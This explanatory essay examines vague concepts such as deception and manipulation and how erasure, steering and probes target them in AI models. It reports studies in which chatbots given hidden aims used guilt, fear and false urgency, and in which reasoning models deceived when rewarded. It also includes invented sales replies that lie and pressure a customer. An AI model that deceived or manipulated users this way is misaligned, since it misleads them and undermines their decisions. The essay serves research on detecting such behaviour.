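# Erasing, steering and detecting vague concepts such as deception and manipulation in AI models

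## Graded concepts and the three ways of targeting them in a model

Developers of AI models often want to target one concept in a model without affecting the rest. They may want an image generator to stop imitating a living painter, or a chatbot to stop deceiving its users. There are three kinds of methods for this. Erasure changes a model so that it can no longer produce the concept, or so that the concept can no longer be read from its internal workings. Steering pushes the model towards or away from the concept while it generates a response. Detection uses probes and classifiers to flag cases of the concept as they occur. All three depend on someone having decided what belongs to the concept, and people often cannot agree on this for deception, manipulation or an artist's style.

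Suppose a customer asks the AI assistant on a retailer's website whether a cordless vacuum cleaner would suit a large house. The assistant writes four sentences about the strong suction and quiet motor, then mentions in half a sentence that the battery lasts twelve minutes. Everything it writes is true. Some readers will consider this manipulation, others will consider it ordinary salesmanship, and quite a few will be unsure, even though they can see the whole exchange.

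### Vagueness and what people confuse it with

A concept is vague if it has borderline cases, which competent, fully informed judges neither clearly include nor clearly exclude. Philosophers widely accept this criterion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*. Vague concepts are usually also graded, meaning that things fit them to a greater or lesser degree. For example, a man of 1.80 metres is a borderline case of "tall", and a man of 1.85 metres fits the word better.

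Such concepts give rise to an ancient puzzle, the sorites (from *soros*, Greek for heap), which historians usually credit to Eubulides of Miletus in the fourth century BC:

1. Ten thousand grains of sand make a heap.
2. Taking one grain away from a heap always leaves a heap.
3. Therefore a single grain makes a heap.

The claim that 10,000 grains of sand make a heap looks true, and so does the rule that a heap minus one grain is still a heap, yet applying the rule 9,999 times leads to the false conclusion that one grain is a heap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), an argument of this type needs a series of cases in which neighbours differ only slightly, and in which the concept clearly applies at one end and clearly fails at the other. Sales advice can form such a series. The first answer covers a vacuum cleaner's battery as fully as its motor,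 and each later answer has one word fewer about the battery, until none are left. If removing a single word never turns honest advice into manipulation, the last answer is as honest as the first. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to accept that one word makes the difference somewhere, and setting a cut-off means choosing that word.

Vagueness is easily confused with ambiguity. In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, Fine (1975) treats a vague word as having too little meaning and an ambiguous word as having too much. He illustrates this with an invented word for whole numbers. Suppose the only rule for "nice" is that every number above 15 is nice and every number below 13 is not. Then 14 is a borderline case because the rule doesn't cover it. If "nice" were ambiguous, it would have two complete rules, say "above 15" and "above 14", and a speaker could clear up the doubt by saying which one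 he meant. Many words are both vague and ambiguous. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) point out that "harmful" can mean physical, emotional or reputational harm, and that even after a reader has settled on emotional harm, it often remains unclear whether a particular case qualifies. Unlike Fine, Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, counts vagueness as a form of ambiguity in which the possible meanings lie close together, such as "taller than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm", whereas the two meanings of "bat", the animal and the baseball bat, are unrelated.

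Doubt about a case can also come from missing facts. A mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese can calculate his body mass index and check whether it exceeds 30. That calculation settles some cases and leaves others open, and better tests may settle more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term "absolute borderline case" only for a case that no possible method of inquiry could settle. The vacuum cleaner answer may involve both kinds of doubt. An investigator could learn from server logs whether the retailer had told the assistant to play down the battery, but would still not know how lopsided a truthful answer has to be before it counts as manipulative.

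Intensity is a separate property: how strongly a clear case of a trait expresses that trait. In *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, Hampton (2007) describes a bully who becomes a better example of the type as he grows more aggressive and hateful, even long after everyone agrees that he is a bully. Hampton's other example is the piano. Bass notes are clearly not high. Across the middle third of the keyboard, people become more and more willing to call a note high, and beyond some point everyone does. Pitch keeps rising after that, so intensity still increases even though membership in "high note" has reached its maximum. Similarly, a threat to embarrass someone and a threat to kill him differ greatly in intensity, though both are clearly threats.

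Finally, a concept may be heterogeneous, meaning its members are of several kinds with little in common. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's example was "game". *Wittgenstein and Word Meaning* (Jurafsky and Matsumoto, 2017) illustrates this with four games that have the features ABC, BCD, ACD and ABD. Any two of them share two features, but no feature occurs in all four. A heterogeneous concept can still have sharp edges. For example, a customs list may put ivory, fireworks and raw milk under one heading, but every item is either on the list or off it. "Tall", by contrast, has a blurred edge and a single dimension. Manipulation is both heterogeneous and blurred, since flattery, time pressure and appeals to guilt have little in common and each shades into acceptable persuasion.

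### Accounts of borderline cases

Philosophers disagree about what a borderline case is. On the epistemic account, which Timothy Williamson defends, the boundary is sharp but nobody can find it. On this view, removing one particular word turns the vacuum cleaner answer into manipulation, and vagueness is only our ignorance of which word it is. In his 1975 paper, Fine argued that the meaning of a vague word allows several boundaries. A sentence is then true if it is true under every allowed way of making its words precise, false if it is false under every one, and otherwise neither. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fine has since grown dissatisfied with this view, and in 2020 he challenged the possibility of borderline cases. Zadeh (1965), in *Fuzzy Sets*, replaced yes-or-no membership with a grade between 0 and 1.

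Zadeh's proposal leaves open what a grade of 0.6 measures. Decock and Douven (2014), in *What is Graded Membership?*, propose an answer that links degrees to admissible boundaries. Douven, Wenmackers and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Graded Membership*, explain the idea, which goes back to the linguists Hans Kamp and Barbara Partee, using two people on the verge of adulthood. If 60% of the admissible boundaries count Alma as an adult, she is an adult to degree 0.6, and if 80% count Bob as one, he is an adult to degree 0.8. Because Bob is more adult than Alma, no admissible boundary can count her as an adult and exclude him.

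Decock and Douven derive the boundaries from the best examples of neighbouring concepts. Many shades have an equal claim to be the best blue or the best green. Their method selects one best shade for every basic colour and draws the boundaries midway between the selected shades. Repeating this for every possible selection produces a thick band of boundaries, and the degree to which a shade is blue is the share of these boundaries that place it on the blue side. Douven and colleagues tested the account in three experiments. They located the regions of typical blue and typical green, computed degrees for the shades in between, and found that these matched the degrees people assigned well enough to support the account. SOPHA's *Category Boundaries in Conceptual Spaces* (2018), a symposium proposal for a French philosophy conference, mentions a similar match for a series of shapes that turn gradually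 from a vase into a bowl, and an extension to adjectives such as "tall" and "expensive". Colours and vases are easier cases than manipulation. The method needs distances between examples, and colour scientists have measured how similar any two shades look, but there is no comparable measurement of the distance between a guilt trip and a sincere plea.

For practical purposes the rival accounts often lead to the same curve. Égré models "tall" by letting the cut-off vary from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve with its centre at 180 cm and a standard deviation of 5 cm. The chance that a person of height *h* counts as tall is then the chance that the cut-off falls below *h*:

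P(tall | *h*) = Φ((*h* − 180) / 5),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives about 0.02 at 170 cm, 0.5 at 180 cm, 0.84 at 185 cm and 0.98 at 190 cm. A follower of Williamson can read 0.84 as the probability that a person of 185 cm lies above the hidden line, Decock and Douven as the share of boundaries he passes, and Zadeh as his grade of membership. Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues (2025), in *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials*, for instance, assume crisp but unknown boundaries for words like "recently" and still end up fitting smooth curves to the judgements of English speakers.

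The accounts give different results when someone combines several judgements. Fine imagines a blob on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both indefinite, but "the blob is pink and red" is false, because no way of sharpening the two words makes both true of one blob. The usual rule for degrees of truth gives a combined statement the value of its least true part, so if each part has a value of 0.5, the whole also gets 0.5 when it should get 0. Fine took this as an argument against degrees of truth in general. The objection has less force when a score covers a single concept in a single case, as it does in most work on AI models.

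### Untypical members and borderline cases

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, early psychology experiments on concepts used categories with exact rules, such as "all red triangles", where every member belongs equally. Rosch and Mervis (1975) instead described some natural categories as having a prototype, meaning the clearest cases and best examples, surrounded by less good members. Typicality is how close a case comes to the prototype. For most English speakers, a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin.

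An atypical member of a category can still be a full member, with a membership degree of 1. A penguin is clearly a bird, and crimson is fully red, though less typical than scarlet. In a borderline case, membership itself is in doubt. Experiments can distinguish the two. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked thirty college students to judge whether an item belonged to a category, for 540 pairs of items and categories, and repeated the same pairs in a separate session. The students agreed with one another, and with their own earlier answers, that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not. They disagreed about bookends, and many changed their minds between sessions.

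Whether typicality and membership have a common source is a matter of dispute. The psychologists Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith argued that they do not, since robins and penguins differ in the one and not in the other. Hampton replied that two measures can depend on the same quantity and still behave differently. Let *x* be the similarity of a case to the prototype, and compare

*f*(*x*) = e^*x* / (1 + e^*x*) and *g*(*x*) = e^*x*.

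As *x* goes from 4 to 6, *f* rises only from 0.982 to 0.998, while *g* rises from about 55 to about 403. In Hampton's model, membership behaves like *f* and flattens out near 1, while typicality keeps rising with similarity. Hampton supported this with McCloskey and Glucksberg's own data on 482 items in 17 categories, where the share of people who answered yes followed an S-shaped curve as rated typicality increased. So typicality predicts membership well on average, but near the top of the scale it can vary a lot while membership hardly changes.

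A forged invoice in dry, courteous language is clearly deceptive but atypical, just as a penguin is clearly a bird but an atypical one. It has none of the pressure or the sob story that people associate with fraud. The vacuum cleaner answer is closer to a borderline case, like the bookends. A detector that fails to flag the invoice has made a mistake, but competent judges may disagree about whether it should flag the vacuum cleaner answer.

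### Cups, bowls and traits

Words for objects can have blurred boundaries just as words for traits do, so "cup" is not clearly a safer target than "manipulation" for a method that needs a clean division. The linguist William Labov showed this in the 1970s by asking people to name drawings of vessels. Jurafsky and Matsumoto use the experiment to show that the answer depends on several things. A vessel about as wide as it is deep is a cup, and as it gets wider it shades into a bowl. If it holds food, people see it as a bowl. Labov's eventual definition of "cup" has eight further features, including a handle, a saucer and a use for hot liquids. The more of these features a vessel has, the further it can depart from the standard proportions before people hesitate to call it a cup. Past that limit they use the word only some of the time, and less often as the proportions become more extreme.

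"Cup" is therefore graded too, and it has many dimensions. It differs from manipulation partly because its borderline cases are rarer. Potters seldom make the vessels that Labov drew, so a kitchen may contain one doubtful cup or none, whereas selective emphasis like that in the vacuum cleaner example turns up in advertisements, job applications and a good deal of friendly advice. The dimensions of manipulation are also harder to pin down. A picture shows a cup's handle and proportions, but whether an answer manipulates may depend on what it leaves out, what the speaker is after and what the listener already knows, and people weigh these differently. Égré notes that with such concepts it is an open question which features count, how to add them up and where to put the cut-off, and that individuals can permissibly differ on all of this.

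Both objects and traits have clear and borderline cases. People disagree about whether an elevator is a vehicle, just as they do about bookends. But if the assistant had claimed a battery life of an hour while it had the correct figure, hardly anyone would hesitate to call that deception.

### Activations, and what the methods do with them

A neural network turns its input, such as text or an image, into long lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer to produce an output. The numbers in between are called activations. A large language model typically computes several thousand of them at every layer for each word or piece of a word. Each of these lists is a vector, which gives the position of a point in a space with one dimension per number, just as two numbers give a position on a map.

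A direction in this space is an arrow from one region to another. To find one for pushy sales talk, a researcher could write a hundred contrast pairs, each with a pushy answer and an even-handed answer to the same question, run them through the model, and average the activations for each kind of answer. The arrow from the even-handed average to the pushy one is a candidate for the concept's direction, and a new answer's score is how far its activations lie along that arrow. The score has no built-in threshold at which manipulation begins. It may rise with membership, typicality or intensity, and the researcher can't tell which from the score alone, because that depends a good deal on the pairs used to find the direction.

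Erasure removes a model's capacity for a concept. With an image generator, developers commonly retrain part of the network until prompts with the painter's name produce pictures in another style. With a language model, they can instead edit the activations by subtracting their component along the concept's direction. In its standard form, the change applies to every input, so the developer must decide in advance what to remove. If the target includes truthful but one-sided praise, the assistant may lose the ability to recommend anything. If it doesn't, the assistant can still give the vacuum cleaner answer and others that some customers would resent.

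Steering leaves the model's capacity in place and shifts its behaviour during generation. The developer adds a vector to the activations, usually a concept's direction multiplied by some number. A positive number strengthens the trait, a negative one weakens it, and zero leaves the model unchanged. Steering seems to suit graded concepts because the developer can adjust the multiplier by any amount, but it is hard to know how much is enough. Steering against manipulation might soften a blatant threat into a milder one that is still clearly manipulative. The same setting might make the vacuum cleaner answer balanced, or reduce it to a list of specifications that doesn't help anyone choose.

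A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. A text classifier does a similar job from the words alone. Both produce a score for each case, and neither changes what the model does unless someone connects it to a further step. Égré describes how a classifier usually computes a raw score, the logit, and converts it into a probability. With two classes, this conversion is again Hampton's function *f*. An operator then has to choose a threshold, the lowest score at which the detector flags a case, and Égré observes that this choice depends partly on how harmful the possible errors would be. A bank that screens messages for fraud may accept many false alarms to avoid one miss, while a shop that screens its own assistant may not. Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn that when a language model forces a borderline case into a crisp label, the label hides the grey zone.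 With the threshold at 0.5, a manager who sees only the flags would learn that the vacuum cleaner answer was manipulative, but not that it had scored 0.52.

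## Where deception and manipulation shade into acceptable speech

Anyone who sets a threshold for deception or manipulation first has to define the word. Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of either, but the definitions below are close to ordinary usage, and each has at least one element that comes in degrees.

| Term | Definition | What comes in degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | Asserting something that one believes to be false | How confident the speaker is that it is false |
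| Misleading with true statements | Saying something true in order to give a false impression | How strongly the words suggest the falsehood, and how far the impression is from the truth |
| Deceptive omission | Leaving out a fact so that the listener forms or keeps a false belief | How much the fact matters, and how deliberately the speaker left it out |
| Strategic deception | Creating or maintaining a false belief as a means to a further goal | How firmly the speaker intends it, how false the belief is and how much harm it does |
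| Manipulation | Influencing someone by trickery, by pressure or by getting around their reasoning | How far the influence bypasses reasoning, how hidden it is and how much harm it does |

### Lying, misleading and leaving things out

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a person lies under the traditional definition if they make a statement to someone else, believe it to be false and intend that person to believe it. The statement need not actually be false. In a short story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks this is false, but the comrade happens to be there and the guards catch him. By the traditional definition the prisoner lied, even though the guards ended up with a true belief.

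To deceive people, one has to succeed in giving them a false belief, which one can do without words. Immanuel Kant's example is packing a bag as though for a holiday, to catch a thief. This is strategic deception, but few people would object to it.

Philosophers disagree about whether a liar must intend to deceive. Suppose a student who cheated on an exam tells the dean that he didn't. He knows the dean won't believe him, but he also knows the dean only punishes students who confess. Thomas Carson counts this as a lie, because the student vouches for something he knows to be false. It isn't a lie by the traditional definition, because the student is not trying to change what the dean believes.

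Speakers can also be unsure whether what they say is true. In *Lying and Insincerity*, Marsili imagines a politician, George, who announces that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction. If George is certain that it has none, he is lying. If he thinks it probably has none, he still seems to be lying, but if he has no idea, it is unclear whether he is. It would be hard to justify an exact threshold, such as requiring George to be at least 75% confident that his claim is false rather than 70%. Marsili proposes that a speaker is insincere if he is more confident that his statement is false than that it is true. The boundary is still fuzzy around that point, but the lie becomes clearer as the speaker grows more confident that the statement is false. Marsili had already argued that lying comes in degrees in *Lying as a scalar phenomenon* (2014).

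People can also deceive each other with the truth. John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, which is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. Philosophers call this a palter, and most of them distinguish it from a lie, but the distinction is blurred. Marsili notes that someone who asks "Did you know that Romualda is pregnant?", knowing that she isn't, intuitively seems to be lying, even though the question asserts nothing. Experiments also suggest that ordinary speakers separate lying from misleading less neatly than philosophers had assumed.

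Omission is harder to classify. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan count keeping someone from learning a truth as deception. Critics reply that not knowing a fact is different from being wrong about it, as someone who doesn't know the capital of Estonia differs from someone who thinks it is Riga. But when people seek advice, ignorance easily leads to error. A customer who asks whether a vacuum cleaner suits a large house, and hears nothing about the battery, will probably assume that the battery is fine. The more reason she has to expect the assistant to mention a problem, the more misleading its silence is.

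Some false statements are harmless because the listener doesn't take them literally. A servant who tells an unwelcome visitor "Madam is not at home" may mean only that she does not want company, and expect the visitor to understand this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes such polite untruths from white lies, which do deceive. A husband who calls his wife's new dress flattering, when he finds it ugly, wants her to believe him. Negotiators who say "That is the highest I can go" are somewhere in between, because two cynical, experienced negotiators may both disregard the phrase, while a beginner might believe it. Labelling examples is harder when a user asks a model to play a liar, because this raises the same question of whether the listener expects the truth.

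### A ladder of eight replies

The replies below are all to the customer with the large house. We assume that her house takes about forty minutes to clean and that she has mentioned her daughter's asthma.

1. Plain advice: "Probably not. The battery lasts twelve minutes and a house that size takes about forty. The corded model would suit you better."
2. Balanced recommendation: "It's quiet and the suction is strong, but the battery lasts twelve minutes, so you'd have to recharge it three times. If you don't mind cleaning in stages, I'd buy it."
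3. Vivid appeal: "Imagine never dragging a cord up the stairs again. The battery lasts twelve minutes, so you'd do a room or two at a time, but you'll love how light it feels."
4. Lopsided emphasis: four true sentences about the strong suction and quiet motor, then half a sentence about the twelve-minute battery.
5. Omission: the same four sentences, and nothing about the battery.
6. Misleading truth: "The motor is strong enough for a house of any size, and the battery keeps it at full power to the very end of the charge."
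7. Open pressure: "The battery lasts twelve minutes, so you'd have to recharge it three times. But your daughter has asthma, and she breathes that dust every day you put this off. Could you forgive yourself if she had an attack?"
8. Lies and pressure: "The battery lasts a full hour. I have two left and the price doubles at midnight. A mother who cared about her daughter's lungs wouldn't sleep on it." The claims about the battery, the stock and the price are all false.

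The order is a judgement about how readily people would call each reply manipulative, and someone could reasonably swap replies 6 and 7. Reply 6 deceives without applying any pressure, while reply 7 applies a lot of pressure but gives the customer every fact she needs. Deception therefore doesn't increase steadily up the ladder. A perfect deception detector would flag replies 6 and 8 but not 7, while a manipulation detector should probably flag all three. Replies 4 and 5 are the most likely borderline cases for both concepts.

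How much harm a reply does depends on the situation as well as the wording. In reply 5, the customer is frustrated and loses the money she spent on a vacuum cleaner. If she were buying a portable oxygen machine for a long flight, the same omission about the battery could kill her.

### Three accounts of manipulation, and some attempts to combine them

*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Robert Noggle, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) opens with ten everyday tactics that people commonly call manipulation, including charm, guilt trips, nagging, exaggeration and making someone doubt her own judgement. Most philosophers who have tried to define manipulation start by treating it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

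One account defines manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reason. Subliminal advertising, as popularly imagined, would be the clearest example. Taken literally, this account is too narrow, because a person on a guilt trip is still deliberating. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum therefore define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Their definition covers misdirection and much deception, but it misses a teenager who nags for a new phone, because the teenager hides neither the nagging nor its purpose. A third account counts any non-rational influence as manipulation. This is too broad, because it would include graphic pictures of diseased lungs in an anti-smoking campaign, and even a smart suit at a job interview.

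On the trickery account, a manipulator gets people to adopt a faulty state of mind. In a 1996 paper, Noggle described three ideals: beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and emotions should fit the situation. Shakespeare's Iago violates all of them when he fills Othello with false beliefs and unwarranted jealousy. Defenders of this account disagree about whose standard counts. Claudia Mills holds that the manipulator must know the reasons he offers are bad, while Jason Hanna asks whether they are in fact bad. Emotional blackmail is a problem for both views, since "do this or I'll stop speaking to you" may be true.

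The pressure account fits blackmail and nagging better. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if the patient doesn't take a drug. The patient is not convinced, but takes it to stay on good terms. They place such cases between rational persuasion, which exerts no pressure, and coercion, which the target can hardly resist. The scale has no natural point where manipulation begins. The account also leaves out pure trickery, and most of its defenders claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation.

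Whether reply 7 is manipulative depends on the account. The customer can see that the assistant is using her guilt to sell her a vacuum cleaner, so the influence isn't hidden, and Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition excludes it. On the trickery account, the answer depends on whether her guilt is warranted. If she already owns a good vacuum cleaner and uses it every other day, she has no reason to feel guilty, so the reply is manipulative. If the carpets haven't been cleaned for months, some guilt may be appropriate. On the pressure account, the reply is manipulative either way, because it makes her feel like a bad mother if she says no. Reply 6 counts as hidden influence and as trickery, but it involves no pressure.

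Several philosophers have tried to combine the accounts. Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as deception or pressure, and later restricted pressure to cases that play on a supposed weakness. Sapir Handelman's proposal resembles a map with plain persuasion in one corner, one side for lying and another for coercion, and he adds a further dimension for control. More recently, Noggle has argued that both forms induce a mistake. Trickery produces a faulty state of mind, and pressure makes people act against their own better judgement. That may not fit every case, since the doctor's patient could sensibly decide to take a pill for the sake of a good relationship.

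Others doubt that any definition will work. Felicia Ackerman lists features such as deceptiveness, pressure and appeals to non-rational impulses, and argues that none is necessary or sufficient. She calls this "combinatorial vagueness". Shlomo Cohen's 2025 book develops a similar view, in which influences resemble the clearest examples of manipulation to varying degrees. They may exploit weaknesses, lack transparency or have effects the target doesn't want, and many of these features vary in degree. This view fits the ladder best, because no single property increases from reply 1 to reply 8, but the later replies have more of the listed features and have them more strongly.

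### Telling manipulation from persuasion in experiments

Experimenters need a definition they can apply to thousands of conversations. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats manipulation as a kind of persuasion. Rational persuaders are open about their goals and offer facts and sound reasons, so they succeed only if their case holds up to the listener's scrutiny. Manipulators deliberately get around or weaken the listener's ability to reason. Under this definition, the process of manipulation is always harmful because it doesn't respect the listener's right to make up their own mind. The outcome is also harmful if the manipulation works and the change is bad for the listener.

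The researchers ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, on public policy, personal finance and health. Participants rated their view from 0 to 100, then either chatted with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges or read a set of cards. Everyone received one-sided information. The researchers gave the model a covert goal in both chat conditions. In one, they told it to use specific manipulative cues, and in the other, they told it not to deceive or invent misinformation. Afterwards, participants rated their view again and decided, for instance, whether to give part of their bonus to a fictional campaign group.

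To measure the process, Akbulut and colleagues had a language model search the public policy chats for eight cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other people or groups
- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The model used at least one cue in 30.3% of responses when it was told to use them, and in 8.8% when it had only the covert goal.

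More manipulative cues did not reliably lead to more belief change. On public policy, both chat conditions moved participants more than the cards did on three of the four measures, but they didn't differ significantly from each other. On finance, the explicit instructions helped strengthen existing beliefs but made no significant difference to how many people switched sides. On health, the model without explicit instructions strengthened existing beliefs less often than the cards did. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while maligning others and casting doubt on people's surroundings were associated with more. These correlations were not corrected for the number of comparisons, and a model may appeal to guilt when a participant is already resisting. But they suggest that counting manipulative tactics is a poor way to estimate how much a conversation influenced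 someone.

The eight cues also draw the line in a different place from the definition. Reply 6 misrepresents the battery to get around the customer's reasoning, which the definition covers, but it contains none of the cues. Replies 7 and 8 contain several. The list also omits lopsided emphasis, and every condition, including the cards, involved a one-sided selection of facts. A detector that copied these eight labels would flag nothing before reply 7.

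### Identifying manipulation and judging it

Identifying manipulation is a separate task from judging whether it is wrong. An interrogator who plays on a terrorist's emotions to find a hidden bomb seems to be manipulating him, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few philosophers consider this wrong on balance. Some hold that manipulation always counts against an action but that saving lives can outweigh it. Others see nothing wrong with manipulation in such a case. Cohen argues that manipulation isn't even typically bad, because his broad concept of it includes much of the tact that social life depends on.

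*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) presents PUPPET, a taxonomy that separates identifying manipulation from evaluating it. To identify manipulation, a reader asks how hidden the influence is, whether it exploits weaknesses and how closely the speaker has tailored it to the target, though not all of these have to be present. To evaluate it, the reader asks whether it serves the user or a competing interest, how vulnerable the user is, how easily the user could reverse the decision, and how unequal the power is between the two sides. A chatbot that secretly steers a lonely user towards seeing friends may therefore be manipulating her for a good purpose. Under Akbulut and colleagues' definition, it would have harmed her by getting around her judgement, even if things turned out well.

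PUPPET also lists seventeen tactics, including gaslighting, guilt, flattery, appeals to authority and hope. Its example of hope is a message asking the user to imagine how amazing life will be after taking the next step. A labeller using only these tactics could flag reply 3 for a similar appeal to hope, even though that reply is well below the point where the eight cues begin to apply. An appeal to authority can also be good evidence if the experts exist and really said it.

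To test the taxonomy, Shen and colleagues had 1,035 people in the US and the UK ask GPT-4o for everyday advice over five to ten exchanges. In four of the six conditions, the model had a hidden harmful or beneficial aim and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Participants' beliefs moved by an average of 15.7 points out of 100, in either direction. People who talked to a model with a harmful aim had twice the odds of shifting towards the harmful belief.

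Two trained annotators also rated 17 conversations from 1 to 5 on how far the model had pursued a hidden aim and how manipulative it had been. They gave identical scores to 13 conversations for the hidden aim but only 6 for manipulation. The sample is very small, and agreement on manipulation looked better on a measure that gives credit for near misses. On that measure, where 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.61 for manipulation and 0.80 for the hidden aim. The annotators therefore probably ranked the conversations similarly for manipulation but gave them different scores.

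Shen and colleagues then scored all the conversations with four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion. Of the nine resulting scores, only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with how far people's beliefs had moved, and the correlation was weak, at 0.137. The detectors may still have identified tactics correctly, because a guilt trip is manipulative even if it doesn't change the listener's beliefs.

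How hidden an influence is may matter more for its effect. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), Smith, Eslami and colleagues had 488 people take advice from a model with a harmful hidden aim. Half the design used an ordinary chat. In the other half, an interface named the tactics in the model's messages, highlighted the wording and explained what the model was trying to achieve. Participants who saw these disclosures shifted 78% less towards the model's aim and rated the model as less ethical and less reliable. Every participant talked to a manipulative model, so general distrust could explain part of the effect, and the experiment doesn't show how people would react to the same warnings on honest advice such as reply 2.

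### Where law and company policy draw the line

Lawmakers can avoid some of these disputes by adding a condition about harm. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative uses of AI, including subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities, but, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, only where they cause or are likely to cause "significant harm". Under the European Commission's guidelines on the article, the ban does not cover lawful persuasion, which may appeal to emotions as well as reason as long as the system is open about its aims and gives accurate information.

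Reply 8 would fail that description of persuasion, but the ban probably wouldn't cover it, because buying one bad vacuum cleaner isn't a significant harm. The same tactics in an advert for a fake cancer cure might qualify. The harm condition excludes most sales talk, but "significant" is also vague. Losing fifty euros clearly isn't significant for most people and losing a home clearly is, but judges will have to decide about the losses in between.

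AI companies' own policies apply to everyday conversations, and they are stricter. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, but its standard of honesty is close to a strict rule. Claude should basically never tell lies, including white lies, or deliberately create false impressions with true statements or selective framing. That rules out reply 6, and also replies 4 and 5 if the assistant meant the customer to misjudge the battery. Claude may appeal to emotions where the appeal is accurate and relevant, so reply 3 is probably acceptable. Whether reply 7 is acceptable depends, as on the trickery account, on whether the fear and guilt fit the facts.

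The constitution's honesty rules apply only to sincere assertions. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives playing devil's advocate or another character as examples of what Anthropic calls "performative assertions". An assistant that plays a crooked salesman at the user's request can therefore give reply 8 word for word without lying, but it would be lying if it gave the same reply to the retailer's customer who had asked a real question.

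OpenAI's Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as a formal framework, sets out how its models should behave. The default behaviours in the first version, listed in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, included "Don't try to change anyone's mind". Read strictly, this would rule out even reply 1 if the customer had already settled on the cordless model. Later versions are more specific. By default, the assistant should neither state falsehoods nor withhold facts that would materially change the user's understanding, though users can waive this, for example to set up a game. It also must not steer users towards an agenda of its own through psychological manipulation, concealment of relevant facts or selective emphasis. Reply 5 breaks the rule about withholding facts. Reply 4 mentions the battery, so whether it breaks any rule depends on how much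 emphasis counts as selective, and on whether the wish to sell the vacuum cleaner is the assistant's agenda or only the retailer's.

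## How labels and example pairs turn a vague concept into a target

Researchers have to turn a rule such as "no selective emphasis" into examples before they can apply it to a model's activations. They usually write a definition, collect contrast pairs or texts for people to annotate, combine the annotators' answers into labels, and have a judge, often another language model, score the results. At each step, borderline cases can drop out or end up with a definite label.

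### The written definition

*MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of 4,000 film dialogues, defines mental manipulation as language that changes or controls a person's psychological state or perception to benefit the manipulator. Read literally, this covers the vivid appeal in reply 3, because the retailer profits when the customer looks forward to a light vacuum cleaner. Its list of eleven manipulation techniques includes "persuasion or seduction". The annotators probably had to judge for themselves where persuasion becomes manipulation.

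A definition can also cover different cases from the list of examples that comes with it. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,000 scenarios for testing chatbots, defines manipulation as covert influence, which would exclude the open guilt trip in reply 7. Yet its fifteen strategies include emotional blackmail, which is often open. A judge who scores the strategies one by one will follow the list rather than the definition.

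Narrower definitions make it easier for raters to agree. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), raters checked how companion chatbots replied to users' goodbyes, looking for six tactics, including emotional pressure to respond and suggestions that the user is leaving too soon. Their agreement was between 0.91 and 1 for each of six apps, where 1 is perfect. But they only judged whether a message contained a listed tactic. Whoever wrote the list had already decided that "Leaving so soon?" is manipulative, rather than just friendly, when a chatbot says it.

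Researchers can also replace human judgement with a mechanical rule. *The Point of No Return* (Merrill and Srivastava, 2026) placed four reasoning models in five situations where deception is rewarded but nobody asks for it. In a card game, a move counts as deceptive if the rank a player announces doesn't match the cards, which leaves no borderline cases. A used-car seller counts as deceptive if he conceals or downplays a known defect. Some cases remain borderline under this rule, because even a full list of the car's defects doesn't settle how lightly he can mention one before he is downplaying it. A maze guide who is paid for every instruction counts as deceptive if he recommends a move that isn't on a shortest path. That rule is precise, but it also labels a guide who misreads the map as deceptive.

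### Contrast pairs

Let *h*(*x*) be the activations for a text *x*. From *n* contrast pairs, each with a positive example *x*⁺ and a negative example *x*⁻, a researcher can compute a direction

*v* = (1/*n*) Σ [*h*(*x*ᵢ⁺) − *h*(*x*ᵢ⁻)]

and score any new text by *s*(*x*) = *v* · *h*(*x*), which measures how far its activations lie along *v*. The simplest threshold is the midpoint between the average scores of the two groups.

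Suppose the positive examples all resemble reply 8, the negative ones all resemble reply 1, and the researcher rescales the scores so that the two averages are 1 and 0. The threshold is then the midpoint, 0.5. The pairs don't determine where replies 4 and 5 fall, or whether people start to have doubts near 0.5. If reply 5, which omits the battery, scores 0.4, the detector doesn't flag it. If the researcher had used replies like it as positive examples and found the same direction, the midpoint would have been 0.2 and the detector would have flagged it.

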